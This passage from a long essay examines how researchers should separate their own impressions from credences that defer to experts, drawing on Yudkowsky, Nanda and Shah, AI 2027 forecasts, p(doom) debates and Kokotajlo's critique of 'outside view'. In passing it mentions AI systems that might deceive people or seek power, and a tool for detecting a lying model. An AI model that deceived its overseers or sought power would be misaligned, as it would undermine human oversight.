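Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with John, the bank got a new governor and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had tended to fall, then grew by 2.3%. This is weak evidence, since economies speed up for many reasons. A reader commenting on *Inadequacy and Modesty* also questioned how badly Japan had been doing. From 1992 to 2007, the reader wrote, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%. The reader argued only that this was a poor example of experts clearly blundering, not that the bank's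 policy had been right.

Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked the example, and he raises the obvious objection himself. Governments ignore most outsiders' suggestions, and the few they try are usually the ones with the most support from prominent economists, which a modest person had the least reason to doubt. Here, Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. Someone who favours modesty could say that some mainstream experts had corrected others and that Yudkowsky had merely agreed with the correction.

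He replies that he never claimed to have discovered anything. He claims that a rich democracy's central bank can go on making a mistake that famous economists have described in print, with trillions of dollars at stake, and that a person without much training in economics can tell which critics are right. If he is right about Japan, that one example shows that this can happen, however he chose it. But it can't show how reliably an amateur picks the right critics. Judging that would require knowing about all the disputes in which he took a side, including the unsettled ones.

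The example also counts less against Lewis's view than against simply trusting whoever is in charge. Lewis could have consulted monetary economists in general, not just the bank, found that many of them thought the bank was making a mistake, and reached Yudkowsky's conclusion by deferring to them.

### How many good-looking ideas are good?

Yudkowsky does not expect people to outdo the experts often. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, his fourth chapter, he compares choosing a side in a dispute between experts to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, and contributing something new to a healthy field to winning the race yourself. He thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, after years of work each time. About once a year, they might combine other people's unorthodox ideas and do better for themselves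 than they would have by following the standard advice.

One of his own attempts was to treat his wife's severe winter depression. An hour a day in front of a light box had not helped, but a holiday in the Chilean sun had. He could find no published study of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 on 130 bulbs and hung them around the house. Over the next two winters she was much better. He also spent weeks researching a meal-replacement drink and months adjusting it to try to control his weight, but it did not work.

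A long comment under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion, makes what may be the most serious objection to Yudkowsky's method. He explains why society might overlook a good idea, but someone with an idea that *looks* good needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that nobody has adopted it.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that only 2% of the medical ideas that look good to a careful amateur would actually work, that doctors overlook 80% of the good ones, and that they adopt none of the bad ones. The chance that an unadopted idea works is then

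(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 1.6%.

If doctors overlooked only 10% of good ideas, the chance of success would be about 0.2%, so the amateur has learned something useful from thinking about the doctors' incentives. Even knowing this, at $600 per test, she should expect to spend around $37,000 for each success. If a quarter of her good-looking ideas would work, the chance rises to 21% and the expected cost falls to less than $3,000. Whether she should test her ideas depends mostly on how good they are, which she can't learn by studying doctors.

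Yudkowsky comes closest to answering this when he tells people to choose their battles, because most things that look broken offer an outsider no way to profit. The commenter replies that people already take this into account when deciding which ideas look good. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, similarly asks those who claim to detect faults in major institutions for decent evidence of their own abilities. The book's later examples provide little. In several of them, Yudkowsky gives people advice but removes the details of their situations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the advice could be good or terrible depending on those details.

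Yudkowsky's remedy is to bet on everything that will have a known answer. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the range where its mass might lie. Suppose it was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Someone who had started out 90% sure that it existed should by then have been

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 47%

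sure, so the bet made sense only for a person who thought the physicists' original case deserved less than about 91% confidence. Yudkowsky thought so, lost, and came to trust such predictions more. The bet turned a vague distrust of physicists into a number that he could be wrong about. One loss at roughly even odds is little evidence, however, and a person would need many such bets to find out how good her judgment was.

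This remedy is of limited use for the largest questions in alignment, such as whether AI systems far more capable than people would deceive them, because nobody can settle bets on those questions yet. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the lack of feedback makes the field's consensus less trustworthy, but it also leaves each researcher with little evidence that her own model is any better. When asked why MIRI thought it could do better than academia, he answered that individual donations funded it, so its researchers did not have to compete for journal publications and could attempt long, risky projects. That is a good reason to expect MIRI to make different mistakes from academics, but expecting it to make fewer also requires believing that its donors could recognise good alignment research.

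### Why research needs more than a conclusion

A researcher may need a model of her own even if she would be more accurate without one. Neel Nanda helps explain why in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), written while he was at Anthropic working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He uses "inside view" in the looser sense, to mean a clear argument in his own head that leads from reasonable starting points to a conclusion without deferring to anyone.

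He considers four reasons for forming one. It might bring you closer to the truth, but he is mostly unconvinced, because he can easily find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, then average their opinions. It might help the community notice errors, which he considers worth about 5% of his effort at most. It makes the work easier to care about, which matters most to him personally. Finally, it improves research, because a researcher makes many small decisions every day that depend on why the work matters and what is really going on.

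Suppose a researcher is building a tool to detect when an AI model is lying, and it works on one model but fails on the next. A colleague she trusts is 80% confident in this line of research, but that number doesn't help her decide what to try now. Knowing his reasoning would help. If he thinks such tools should work because a lying model must still represent the truth somewhere inside it, she can check whether she is looking in the wrong place in the second model.

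Nanda imagines ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. His all-things-considered view should give each of them 10%, but he thinks he would achieve more by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on the corresponding research, even if only one of the ten is right. If a year on the right project produces one unit of progress, choosing at random gives an expected 0.1. Splitting the year equally among all ten projects also gives 0.1 if progress is proportional to time, so Nanda's strategy is better only if five weeks produce less than a tenth of what a year does. That seems likely when it can take months to understand a project. He could follow this strategy while still believing that his chosen researcher is probably wrong.

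### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In a second 2022 post, Nanda gave practical advice on forming inside views but said that people wildly overrated them. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment. He thought the main reason to have an inside view was to do better research, and he was surprised that the post mostly left this out. He quoted Nanda's earlier post back to him.

In Shah's example, Alice, an alignment expert, tells a newcomer, Bob, that the most valuable thing to work on is probably the robustness of neural networks. She has compressed a detailed picture of the risks and possible solutions into one word. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that she did not have in mind and that does nothing for alignment. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of useful progress. If Bob instead thinks the problem through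 for himself and concludes that impact regularisation, which means training AI systems to avoid large side effects, is more valuable, he might have a 50% chance of useful progress, because he would know what he was trying to achieve.

Alice has more experience, so if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. Suppose he is 90% confident that she is. Let useful progress be worth 10 units in whichever area really is more valuable and 1 unit in the other. The expected value of each project is then:

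- Robustness: 0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.091
- Impact regularisation: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.95

Bob should work on impact regularisation, because its expected value is about ten times higher, while believing that he is probably wrong about its importance. This conclusion depends heavily on Shah's illustrative 1% chance that Bob would make useful progress on robustness. If that chance were above roughly 10%, Bob should follow Alice's advice. Shah accepts something close to this, since he adds that Bob would probably do more good by carrying out Alice's own research plan, if she were there to guide him, than by working on either project.

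So Bob's model doesn't have to be original. He could learn Alice's model from her, and by Aird's definition, the conclusions he drew from her reasons would still be part of his independent impression. Nanda similarly thinks a mentor's job is to lend a newcomer a way of thinking, which the newcomer gradually absorbs and builds on.

In his reply, Nanda strongly agreed that someone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, regardless of how accurate it is, and said he had undersold this. He had also been writing for people in policy and operations, who were under pressure from others to form inside views. Shah had assumed that the post was for researchers. He wanted people in non-research roles to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions, but didn't think each of them needed a detailed opinion on which research was most promising.

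They agreed that nobody reasons about AI entirely from first principles. Nanda describes a spectrum and uses his own views as an example. At first he thought AGI was frightening because intelligence is important and smart people were worried. Later he could explain that training might produce a network with a different goal from the intended one, and that such a network might have a reason to seek power. He still took it on trust that AGI would arrive and that it would come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

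Shah suggests measuring how detailed a view is by repeatedly dividing its main claim into smaller claims until you reach ones you have to take on trust. For example, he had an inside view of one method of forecasting AI but had never examined the data behind its assumption about progress in computer chips.

Nanda and Shah disagreed more about what it takes to understand an expert. In the second post, Nanda claimed that understanding other people's views is much more important than evaluating them. He aimed to restate a person's gears-level model (one whose parts constrain each other) in a form that the person would endorse. He could then compare several such models and derive new predictions. Shah found it hard to imagine someone who understood a view well enough to do this but couldn't evaluate it. Nanda gave the example of the belief that AGI will arrive soon. He could see how it followed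 if larger models kept improving at the same rate, but not why people expected that to happen. He still felt that he understood the view, and thought he might comfortably defer on the missing step. Shah replied that the missing step was the part of the view Nanda did not understand, and that his uncertainty about it would affect any decision based on the view.

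## The case for keeping two credences and saying which is reported

Lewis wants people to believe what the experts believe, while Shah wants researchers to think problems through for themselves. A researcher can do both if she keeps two credences, one from her own reasoning and one that defers to the experts. Lewis recommends this himself, because he worries that modest people could rely on others to do the research. If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence, and expert opinion would stop improving. He thinks a researcher can build her own model, argue in public that the experts are wrong, and still believe that she is more likely to be mistaken than they are. Most people who do this will fail, but a few may find something the experts missed.

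### What to say and what to act on

Aird tries to keep his independent impressions separate from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting. He bases his decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs.

For example, Aird finds it plausible that humanity is more likely to end up in a dystopia it can't escape than to go extinct, and that people should pay more attention to such dystopias. Few people who have thought hard about these risks seem to agree, so his all-things-considered belief is weaker, and he uses that weaker belief to guide his research and career. He still sometimes reports his independent impression, because a community that hears only opinions adjusted for what others think could become too certain and too uniform.

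Lewis goes further than Aird in thinking that the impression is usually the more helpful number to publish and that the all-things-considered credence is mostly for private use. Salamon and Rayhawk had asked only that people mark each statement as one or the other. In her comment on Lewis's essay, Zabel said it was best to state both credences, next best to state only the impression, and worst to state only the all-things-considered credence. She feared that calls for modesty would push people towards the last of these. Lewis agreed that this could happen, but thought most people outside the movement were still too immodest for it to do much harm.

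### How an unlabelled number misleads

Suppose that A's impression of some claim is 60% and B's is 10%. A hears B's number, trusts B as much as herself, and reports the average, 35%, without explaining where it came from. B hasn't heard from A and reports 10%. A reader who trusts them equally then averages the two reports:

(0.35 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.225

In terms of the original impressions, this is

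0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225.

The reader meant to weight A and B equally, but B's view ended up with three quarters of the weight. A and the reader both used the numbers they had sensibly. If A had reported 60%, the reader would have arrived at 35%. She would also have arrived at 35% if A had said "35%, after allowing for B", because she could then have used A's figure unchanged.

If B had also moved to 35%, the reader's average would have been right. But she would have seen two people who seemed to agree, without knowing that one found the claim likely and the other found it very unlikely.

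The distortion can persist in a much larger group. Suppose people speak in turn, and everyone after the first reports the midpoint between her own impression and the average of the reports so far. With two people, the first speaker has three quarters of the weight in the final average, as B did. With ten people she still has about 35%, rather than an equal share of 10%, and with a hundred she has about 11%, rather than 1%. Finney's remedy of having people write down their guesses before anyone speaks would prevent this.

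In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett gives a medical example in which nobody reports a number. Ash and Violet are equally good at diagnosing patients. When they disagree, Ash always suspends judgment and Violet always keeps her original opinion. They examine the same patient, and Ash concludes that he has a condition while Violet concludes that he doesn't. After they compare notes, the patient hears that one doctor is undecided and the other thinks he doesn't have it. If he infers that he is probably fine, he counts Violet's opinion twice, since Ash is undecided only because Violet disagreed. The original diagnoses cancel out, so he should favour neither.

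Barnett therefore advises people to combine inclinations, which are roughly impressions, instead of beliefs. He also warns that simply averaging them doesn't work. The right method depends on how reliable each person is and how far their judgments depend on one another. A and B show why. If both began at 50% and each then saw a separate piece of evidence, the reader should multiply their odds:

1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6,

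which is a probability of about 14%. If they saw the same evidence and merely read it differently, multiplying would count it twice, and something nearer to 35% would make more sense. In the first case, the reader who double-counted B and got 22.5% would have ended up closer to the right answer than one who averaged the impressions correctly, but only by luck. To do better on purpose, she would need to know what A and B had each seen, so labels are most useful when people give their reasons too.

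### Whose impressions are worth having?

Grace's idea of keeping separate track records matters more once people publish their impressions, because readers then have to decide how much weight to give those impressions. A record of someone's all-things-considered credences doesn't measure how accurate their impressions are. Suppose a colleague gives 90% to every claim that turns out true and 10% to every claim that turns out false, and a researcher always adopts his credence as her all-things-considered credence. They will both have an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if her own impressions are no better than coin tosses. Anyone who used that score to judge her independent opinion would trust it far too much.

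Conversely, a researcher may have poor impressions but know it, defer to the right people, and give accurate advice. A record of her impressions would also help her decide how much to defer. Yudkowsky came to trust Salamon's judgment as much as his own after one of his lesson plans failed. With a written record of their past disagreements, he might have reached that conclusion earlier, or found that the failure was unusual.

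These records are easiest to keep on questions that people can settle soon, such as whether a planned experiment will work. A researcher who does well on those questions may still have inaccurate impressions about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### Which number for which purpose?

In a debate, people generally want to hear the independent impression. Barnett's example is his own view on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a very good predictor has already filled them according to what it expected you to do. The arguments for taking one box persuade him, and he can answer the arguments for taking both. But many of the decision theorists he most respects would take both, so if he had to bet, he would probably bet that they are right. He still calls himself a one-boxer because that is the view he can defend.

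Someone who runs a survey to combine the answers also needs independent impressions. If she asks only "How likely is this?", some respondents will give their own impressions and others will give credences already adjusted for their colleagues' views. She could ask for both numbers, and the difference between them would also show how much of the apparent agreement comes from deference.

A policymaker who consults only one adviser should get the adviser's all-things-considered credence, because nobody else will correct for the adviser's quirks. If she consults five and plans to weigh their answers against each other, she should ask for their independent impressions. Barnett similarly argues that when a patient plans to give a second opinion as much weight as the first, the second doctor may do best to report her own impression of the case rather than what she believes after hearing from her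 colleague.

A funder who decides alone should use her all-things-considered credence, though she also needs to know whether other funders are already giving the cause enough. It is less clear which credence a panel member should use. Barnett argues that a group can sometimes vote more accurately if its members follow their own inclinations, because the vote then combines their judgments. This works only if they tend to make different mistakes. If the weaker members are wrong whenever the strongest member is, they would do better to copy her vote.

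Shah's example of Bob and Alice suggests that Aird's rule can apply even to choosing a research project, which seems like an exception. One commenter on Aird's post argued that independent impressions should guide research and career decisions, and Aird agreed with part of the argument. In Shah's example, Bob follows his own reasoning about which area to work on, but the calculation that led him to do so used his all-things-considered credence that Alice was right. He therefore used that credence to decide to work from his own model.

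### Lost labels and convenient ones

Labels are easily lost when people repeat a credence. A reader who sees "my impression is 60%, but I'd bet at 35%" may repeat only the more striking number, and whoever hears it next will probably take it for a betting rate. Stating both numbers in the same sentence helps but doesn't prevent this.

Reporting one credence and acting on the other can also look dishonest. A commenter on Lewis's essay imagined a medical researcher who believes she has found a strong link between dental floss and tooth cancer, while other specialists are unconvinced. If she publishes her impression and keeps flossing, people may reasonably wonder whether she believes her own results. The commenter concluded that she would always have to report both credences together.

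People can also use a label to protect a claim from criticism. Suppose someone says that a company's safety plan has an 80% chance of failing and, when a critic objects, replies that this was only her impression and that she really believes 30%. The 80% may still alarm her audience, but she has avoided defending it. She should have given both numbers at the start. The critic can still ask her to defend the 80%, because an impression is supposed to follow from reasons she can state. If the critic finds a flaw in those reasons, she should change the impression, whatever her all-things-considered credence.

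An all-things-considered credence can be harder to challenge. If she had said 30% and explained that she was deferring to people she trusted, the critic would have had to find out who they were and why they thought so.

### The AI Futures Project's two sets of dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, has published both kinds of estimate. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems become superhuman in 2027, along with the forecasts behind it. One forecast was of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The Project's models gave median arrival dates of 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland, who worked on the models, put his own median at 2030. He thought the models might be flawed or leave out important factors, and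 he gave some weight to other methods, which mostly pointed to later dates.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the year in the title was roughly the median of the lead author, Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the year in the story would have taken a lot of work. The team still thought 2027 was at or near the *mode*, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median because AI might arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive in the past.

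According to the first footnote on the front page of *AI 2027*, the story showed something like the authors' mode, and their medians were somewhat later. In a discussion preserved in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one participant quoted the footnote in the authors' defence, then admitted that it didn't give Kokotajlo's own median, which the participant remembered as 2028. The footnote was accurate, but anyone who knew only the title would naturally have taken 2027 as the authors' central estimate.

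### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the models. Much of it concerned an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system can complete at a given success rate. One version of the Project's forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, and the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

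4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. titotal found little justification for choosing this curve. To show how much the choice mattered, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the data, with arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from within a year to never. titotal declined to offer another forecast and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

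The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that imperfect models are worth using because people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will change her career, even if she never thinks about it. The Project thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It also defends the infinite time horizon, because the measure compares AI with people and a system that outperformed them on tasks of every length would have no upper limit.

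But the Project accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. Fixing the main bug titotal found would have moved the median back by about nine months. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together, including those from a second critic, moved one model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

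The corrected median was very close to the 2030 Lifland had given as his own view in April. Because of his general doubts about the model, he had allowed for errors he had not yet found, which is a good argument for keeping a second credence. But this is only one case, and he might have been lucky in how much he allowed. He also moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections, so he evidently didn't think he had fully allowed for them.

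Another reader complained that the forecasters had chosen many of the model's inputs by judgment, so its graphs partly restated what they already believed. Lifland agreed that he had probably done this to some extent without meaning to, but pointed out that the modelling had also changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. The model's output therefore combined data with the forecasters' judgment, without fully representing anyone's impression, and readers needed to know that before deciding how to use it.

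### Does "all things considered" include other people?

In January 2026 Lifland gave both numbers again, using a new model and two new milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It defines a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

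Lifland's all-things-considered median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, about a year and a half later than the model's. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI it was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model's medians for the two milestones were therefore roughly six years apart, and Lifland's about three. His gap was shorter because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which he expected to speed up progress after the first milestone.

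He was correcting for what the model left out, which a person could do without knowing what anyone else believed, so none of this is deference. If he had been deferring to people who expected AI later, he would probably have pushed both dates back. In the three-stage scheme that one commenter suggested for MIRI, most of the adjustment belongs to the second stage, the private signal.

Other people's opinions do have some influence. When AI Futures Project updated its forecasts a few months later, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of their reasons were direct evidence, such as faster growth in time horizons and the growing usefulness of coding agents. But they also gave a little weight to the fact that some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They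 didn't give it more because many other researchers expect it later. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Lifland's in mid-2033. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for a less demanding kind of AGI, even assuming that it arrives this century. Lifland would not have arrived at 2033 if he had given that panel as much weight as himself.

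Lifland uses "all things considered" mainly to mean that he has allowed for factors outside the model. A reader can average his date with other people's without much double-counting. But if she assumes he has already fully accounted for the experts' disagreement, she will trust the date too much. A forecaster can prevent this mistake by listing what he added to the model, as Lifland did.

### Should anyone state a single probability of catastrophe?

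In June 2026 a LessWrong post criticized asking people for their *p(doom)*, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, on the grounds that people don't know what they are comparing. Some take "doom" to mean the death of every human, so someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of humanity and keep the rest alive for study could report a p(doom) of about zero. Some people have the next five or ten years in mind and others the whole century. *Stop talking about p(doom)* had raised the same problem in January 2024, adding that some people give the chance of doom *if* AGI or superintelligence arrives, which may be much higher than the chance that it arrives and doom follows.

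The June post also objected that people double-count each other's opinions, so its author keeps his own view separate from his all-things-considered one. Whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, he fails. In that sense his p(doom) is 100%, and he says this is the number to use in an average. His all-things-considered figure is much lower. But 100% is a poor input, as he half admits when he says it isn't a valid probability. Like a credence of zero, it would override everyone else's in a geometric mean of the odds. Listeners would learn more from "I have tried to imagine this going well and can't", and they could then ask what he tried.

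He would prefer people to report what they have learned. His example is Gloomer, who is pessimistic by temperament and starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then hears of a promising alignment technique and moves to 9 to 1. If someone asks for his p(doom), he says 90%, which sounds like bad news. But learning of the technique has cut his odds by a factor of 11. A listener who had started at even odds and found the evidence equally strong would now be at 1 to 11, or about 8%.

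The same calculation helps readers interpret very precise figures. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reported that his estimate had been 3.38% about a year earlier. The decimals can't mean much when the figure has grown fivefold in a year. But his odds rose about sixfold, so readers can ask which of the year's events he thinks were so much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, and whether they agree.

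The post's last complaint was that giving only a probability makes people sound like spectators of something they could influence. If a man tells his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and reply with 14%, and the exchange may make divorce more likely. Leaders who predict that rival companies or countries won't slow down may similarly be signalling that they don't intend to slow down themselves. Several commenters replied that one person's choices barely change the probability of global catastrophe, so people can forecast it like anything else. That is fair for most people but less so for the head of an AI company, who could avoid the problem by giving two probabilities, one if the companies slow down and one if they don't.

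Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, defended asking people for a figure. He conceded that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and some give figures as low as 0.1%. He thought a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, because the policies they favored followed from those numbers. Another commenter pointed out that researchers who privately expect disaster can seem cheerful until somebody asks them for a figure.

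*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a similar case for asking employees of AI companies for their p(doom). If an employee says less than 1%, the author will try to explain the basic arguments about the risk, but if the answer is 80%, the author would rather discuss what someone in that job ought to do. The author doesn't find the number very useful between two people who already know the arguments. A commenter on *Don't focus on updating P doom* agreed that exchanging models is what really helps, but could quickly tell from a person's number which parts of the model they were likely to be missing.

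Both sides therefore want to discuss the reasons, and they disagree mainly about whether stating a number is a good way to start. Shapira's examples suggest that it is a good way if two people may be very far apart. It hardly matters then whether they give impressions or all-things-considered credences, since neither adjustment nor double-counting is likely to hide the difference between 0.1% and 90%. The distinction matters much more when somebody wants to average the answers or compare 30% with 40%.

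Some people will never look into the reasons behind a credence. A commenter in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thought it fairly reasonable for them to defer to a rough consensus of people they trust. Those who defer need the all-things-considered credence, with the outcome and time period stated, because they have no model of their own to combine with anyone's independent impression.

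## The case that the terms "inside view" and "outside view" mislead

Labelling a credence helps only if listeners understand the label as the speaker meant it. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued that "outside view" had lost any agreed meaning and that people should stop using it, along with "inside view". (On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to make your point without it, as in the party game Taboo.) About two years earlier, he had summarised the research behind *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock's book about unusually accurate forecasters, and urged people to take the outside view far more often. Since then he had noticed people, himself included, using the term for all sorts of reasoning.

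### What people were calling the two views

Kokotajlo drew up two lists from what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, also published them on its website. People had told him they were taking the outside view when they were:

- forecasting from a reference class
- extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of the world economy
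- combining several methods and weighting them by intuition
- correcting for a bias, for example by expecting AGI later because people who expect it soon are more likely to join the field
- deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or the stock market
- distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction
- appealing to a prior, even one that came from intuition alone.

They had said "inside view" when they were:

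- using a gears-level model
- using any model at all, such as one that predicts AI progress from computing power
- deferring to a few people they trusted
- imagining a situation in detail and relying on the intuition this gave them
- extrapolating a trend and arguing that it was the right one to extrapolate
- drawing on expertise in a subject such as neuroscience.

One item, Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive, was on both lists. Kokotajlo thought this was because it looked like an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, but like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the terms are always relative. When people are discussing how a particular computer chip works, the general trend in computing power is the outside view, but when they are already discussing trends, the outside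 view has to be something broader. This would explain the overlap, but it would also mean that a listener can't tell what "outside view" refers to without knowing what the speaker is comparing it with.

Both lists also include deference. By these usages, someone who defers to a survey of experts is taking the outside view and someone who defers to three friends is taking the inside view, although neither is reporting an independent impression.

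Kokotajlo felt that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class, but he hadn't counted. Others had different experiences. One LessWrong commenter had only ever understood the term to mean reference classes or trends. A commenter on the EA Forum said that people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant, and that it was easy to ask when they didn't.

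### Borrowed credibility

Kokotajlo's main charge, which doesn't depend on the exact fraction, is that people trusted other methods more than they should because those methods were also called "outside view". The term had come to sound rigorous because studies had found that forecasters often do better when they use reference classes.

Suppose the researcher who has to forecast how long her safety evaluation will take reflects that people are usually too optimistic about such work. She raises her estimate from three months to four and says she has taken the outside view. But she chose the extra month by intuition, and she didn't ask whether some other bias had pushed her estimate the other way. The studies instead support checking how long the company's past evaluations took. Kokotajlo accepts that correcting by intuition may be reasonable, but he doesn't think it should share a name with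 the method the studies tested.

Kokotajlo also blamed the broad sense of the term for a popular procedure, which he had followed himself. People apply some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods only if they feel they are experts, and average the results using intuitive weights. A LessWrong commenter said this sounds a lot like Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust it. Kokotajlo replied that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not only experts, and that experts often do badly when they forecast from the details. Tetlock's forecasters also begin by breaking a question into parts, which requires some understanding of how the thing works, and they repeat the process from other perspectives before combining the answers. Kokotajlo thought the popular procedure was probably better than raw intuition because it makes people consider more arguments, but he knew of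 no evidence that sorting methods into "inside" and "outside" before averaging them works better than sorting them in any other way.

### Three ways to rewrite one sentence

Kokotajlo wasn't asking anyone to give up the methods. He thought every one of them was appropriate in some situations, and he wanted people to name the one they were using. Suppose someone says, "On the outside view, AI is unlikely to be doing most AI research by 2030." In his vocabulary, she might mean any of the following (the figures in the first are invented):

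- *Reference class forecasting:* "I found twenty predictions that machines would soon take over a skilled profession, and only two came true on time." A critic would want to see the twenty predictions and know how she chose them.
- *Deference:* "Most of the experts in a survey thought it unlikely, and I'm deferring to them." A critic would ask who took part, how the question was worded and how good their earlier forecasts were.
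- *Anti-weirdness heuristic:* "It sounds like science fiction, and I distrust ideas that do." A critic would ask how often ideas that sounded equally strange have turned out to be true.

If the survey turns out to have asked about a different kind of AI, the second claim loses its support and the other two are unaffected. A listener who has already allowed for the survey should disregard the second claim to avoid counting the experts twice, but she could still learn something from the first. The speaker defers to other people's opinions on the question only in the second claim. The other two could be part of the speaker's independent impression, but a listener couldn't have known that from the original sentence.

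One person who read a draft warned Kokotajlo that the substitute "on priors" is unclear in much the same way, so he asks people to say whether a prior comes from intuition, a reference class or a model. Yudkowsky predicted that anyone who took the advice would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" and choose whichever class gave the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo responded by adding "analogy" to his vocabulary, for comparisons that rest on fewer cases or looser similarities. He also thought abuses of "reference class forecasting" would be easier to spot, because the term prompts listeners to ask which reference class the speaker means and why it is the best one.

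### Do the lists track a real difference?

In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2021, Alex Altair praised the writing of *Taboo "Outside View"* but rejected its conclusion. He had long found some version of the distinction extremely helpful, and said that remembering to take the outside view often made his beliefs more accurate. Many items on the lists seemed to him good uses of the terms. He pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", and that nobody proposes to drop those words. He also thought Kokotajlo had misunderstood what tabooing is for. In Altair's view, you set a word aside for a while to remember why you wanted the concept, and then you may go back to using it. He would have told people to consider saying something more specific when they are about to say "outside view", and to consider asking what others mean when they say it.

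Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his original version. He wrote that having to be more specific would often just slow people down if "outside view" were a natural category that everyone understood the same way, but he doubted both conditions. He didn't deny that something might connect the items on each list, but he saw no good evidence that the connection mattered for how much to trust them.

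They also disagreed about whether the advice had helped in practice. Altair remembered that when people said "taboo the outside view", it tended not to help the conversation. Another review, preserved in a 2024 copy of *Taboo "Outside View"*, said that a discussion improved immediately when someone cited the post in person. Kokotajlo asked Altair for examples and suggested that ideally they would poll the community. With only one recollection on each side and no details, we can't tell whether the advice has done more good than harm.

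The EA Forum commenter who had not found the terms confusing gave a better example of their usefulness. Some people had argued that AI was now about as intelligent as an insect and that computers had recently become about as powerful as an insect's brain, so human-level AI might arrive once computers were as powerful as a human brain. The commenter thought this argument neglected an outside view, because clever people had been seeing insect-level intelligence in machines for decades. Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had roughly reached that level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison for the machines of his day. (Another commenter suspected that Bostrom's remark was only a quip.) This history is a good reason to distrust the impression, at least until somebody carefully compares what the machines and the insects can do. But one can explain this without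 the words "outside view", and the commenter agreed that they were far from necessary.

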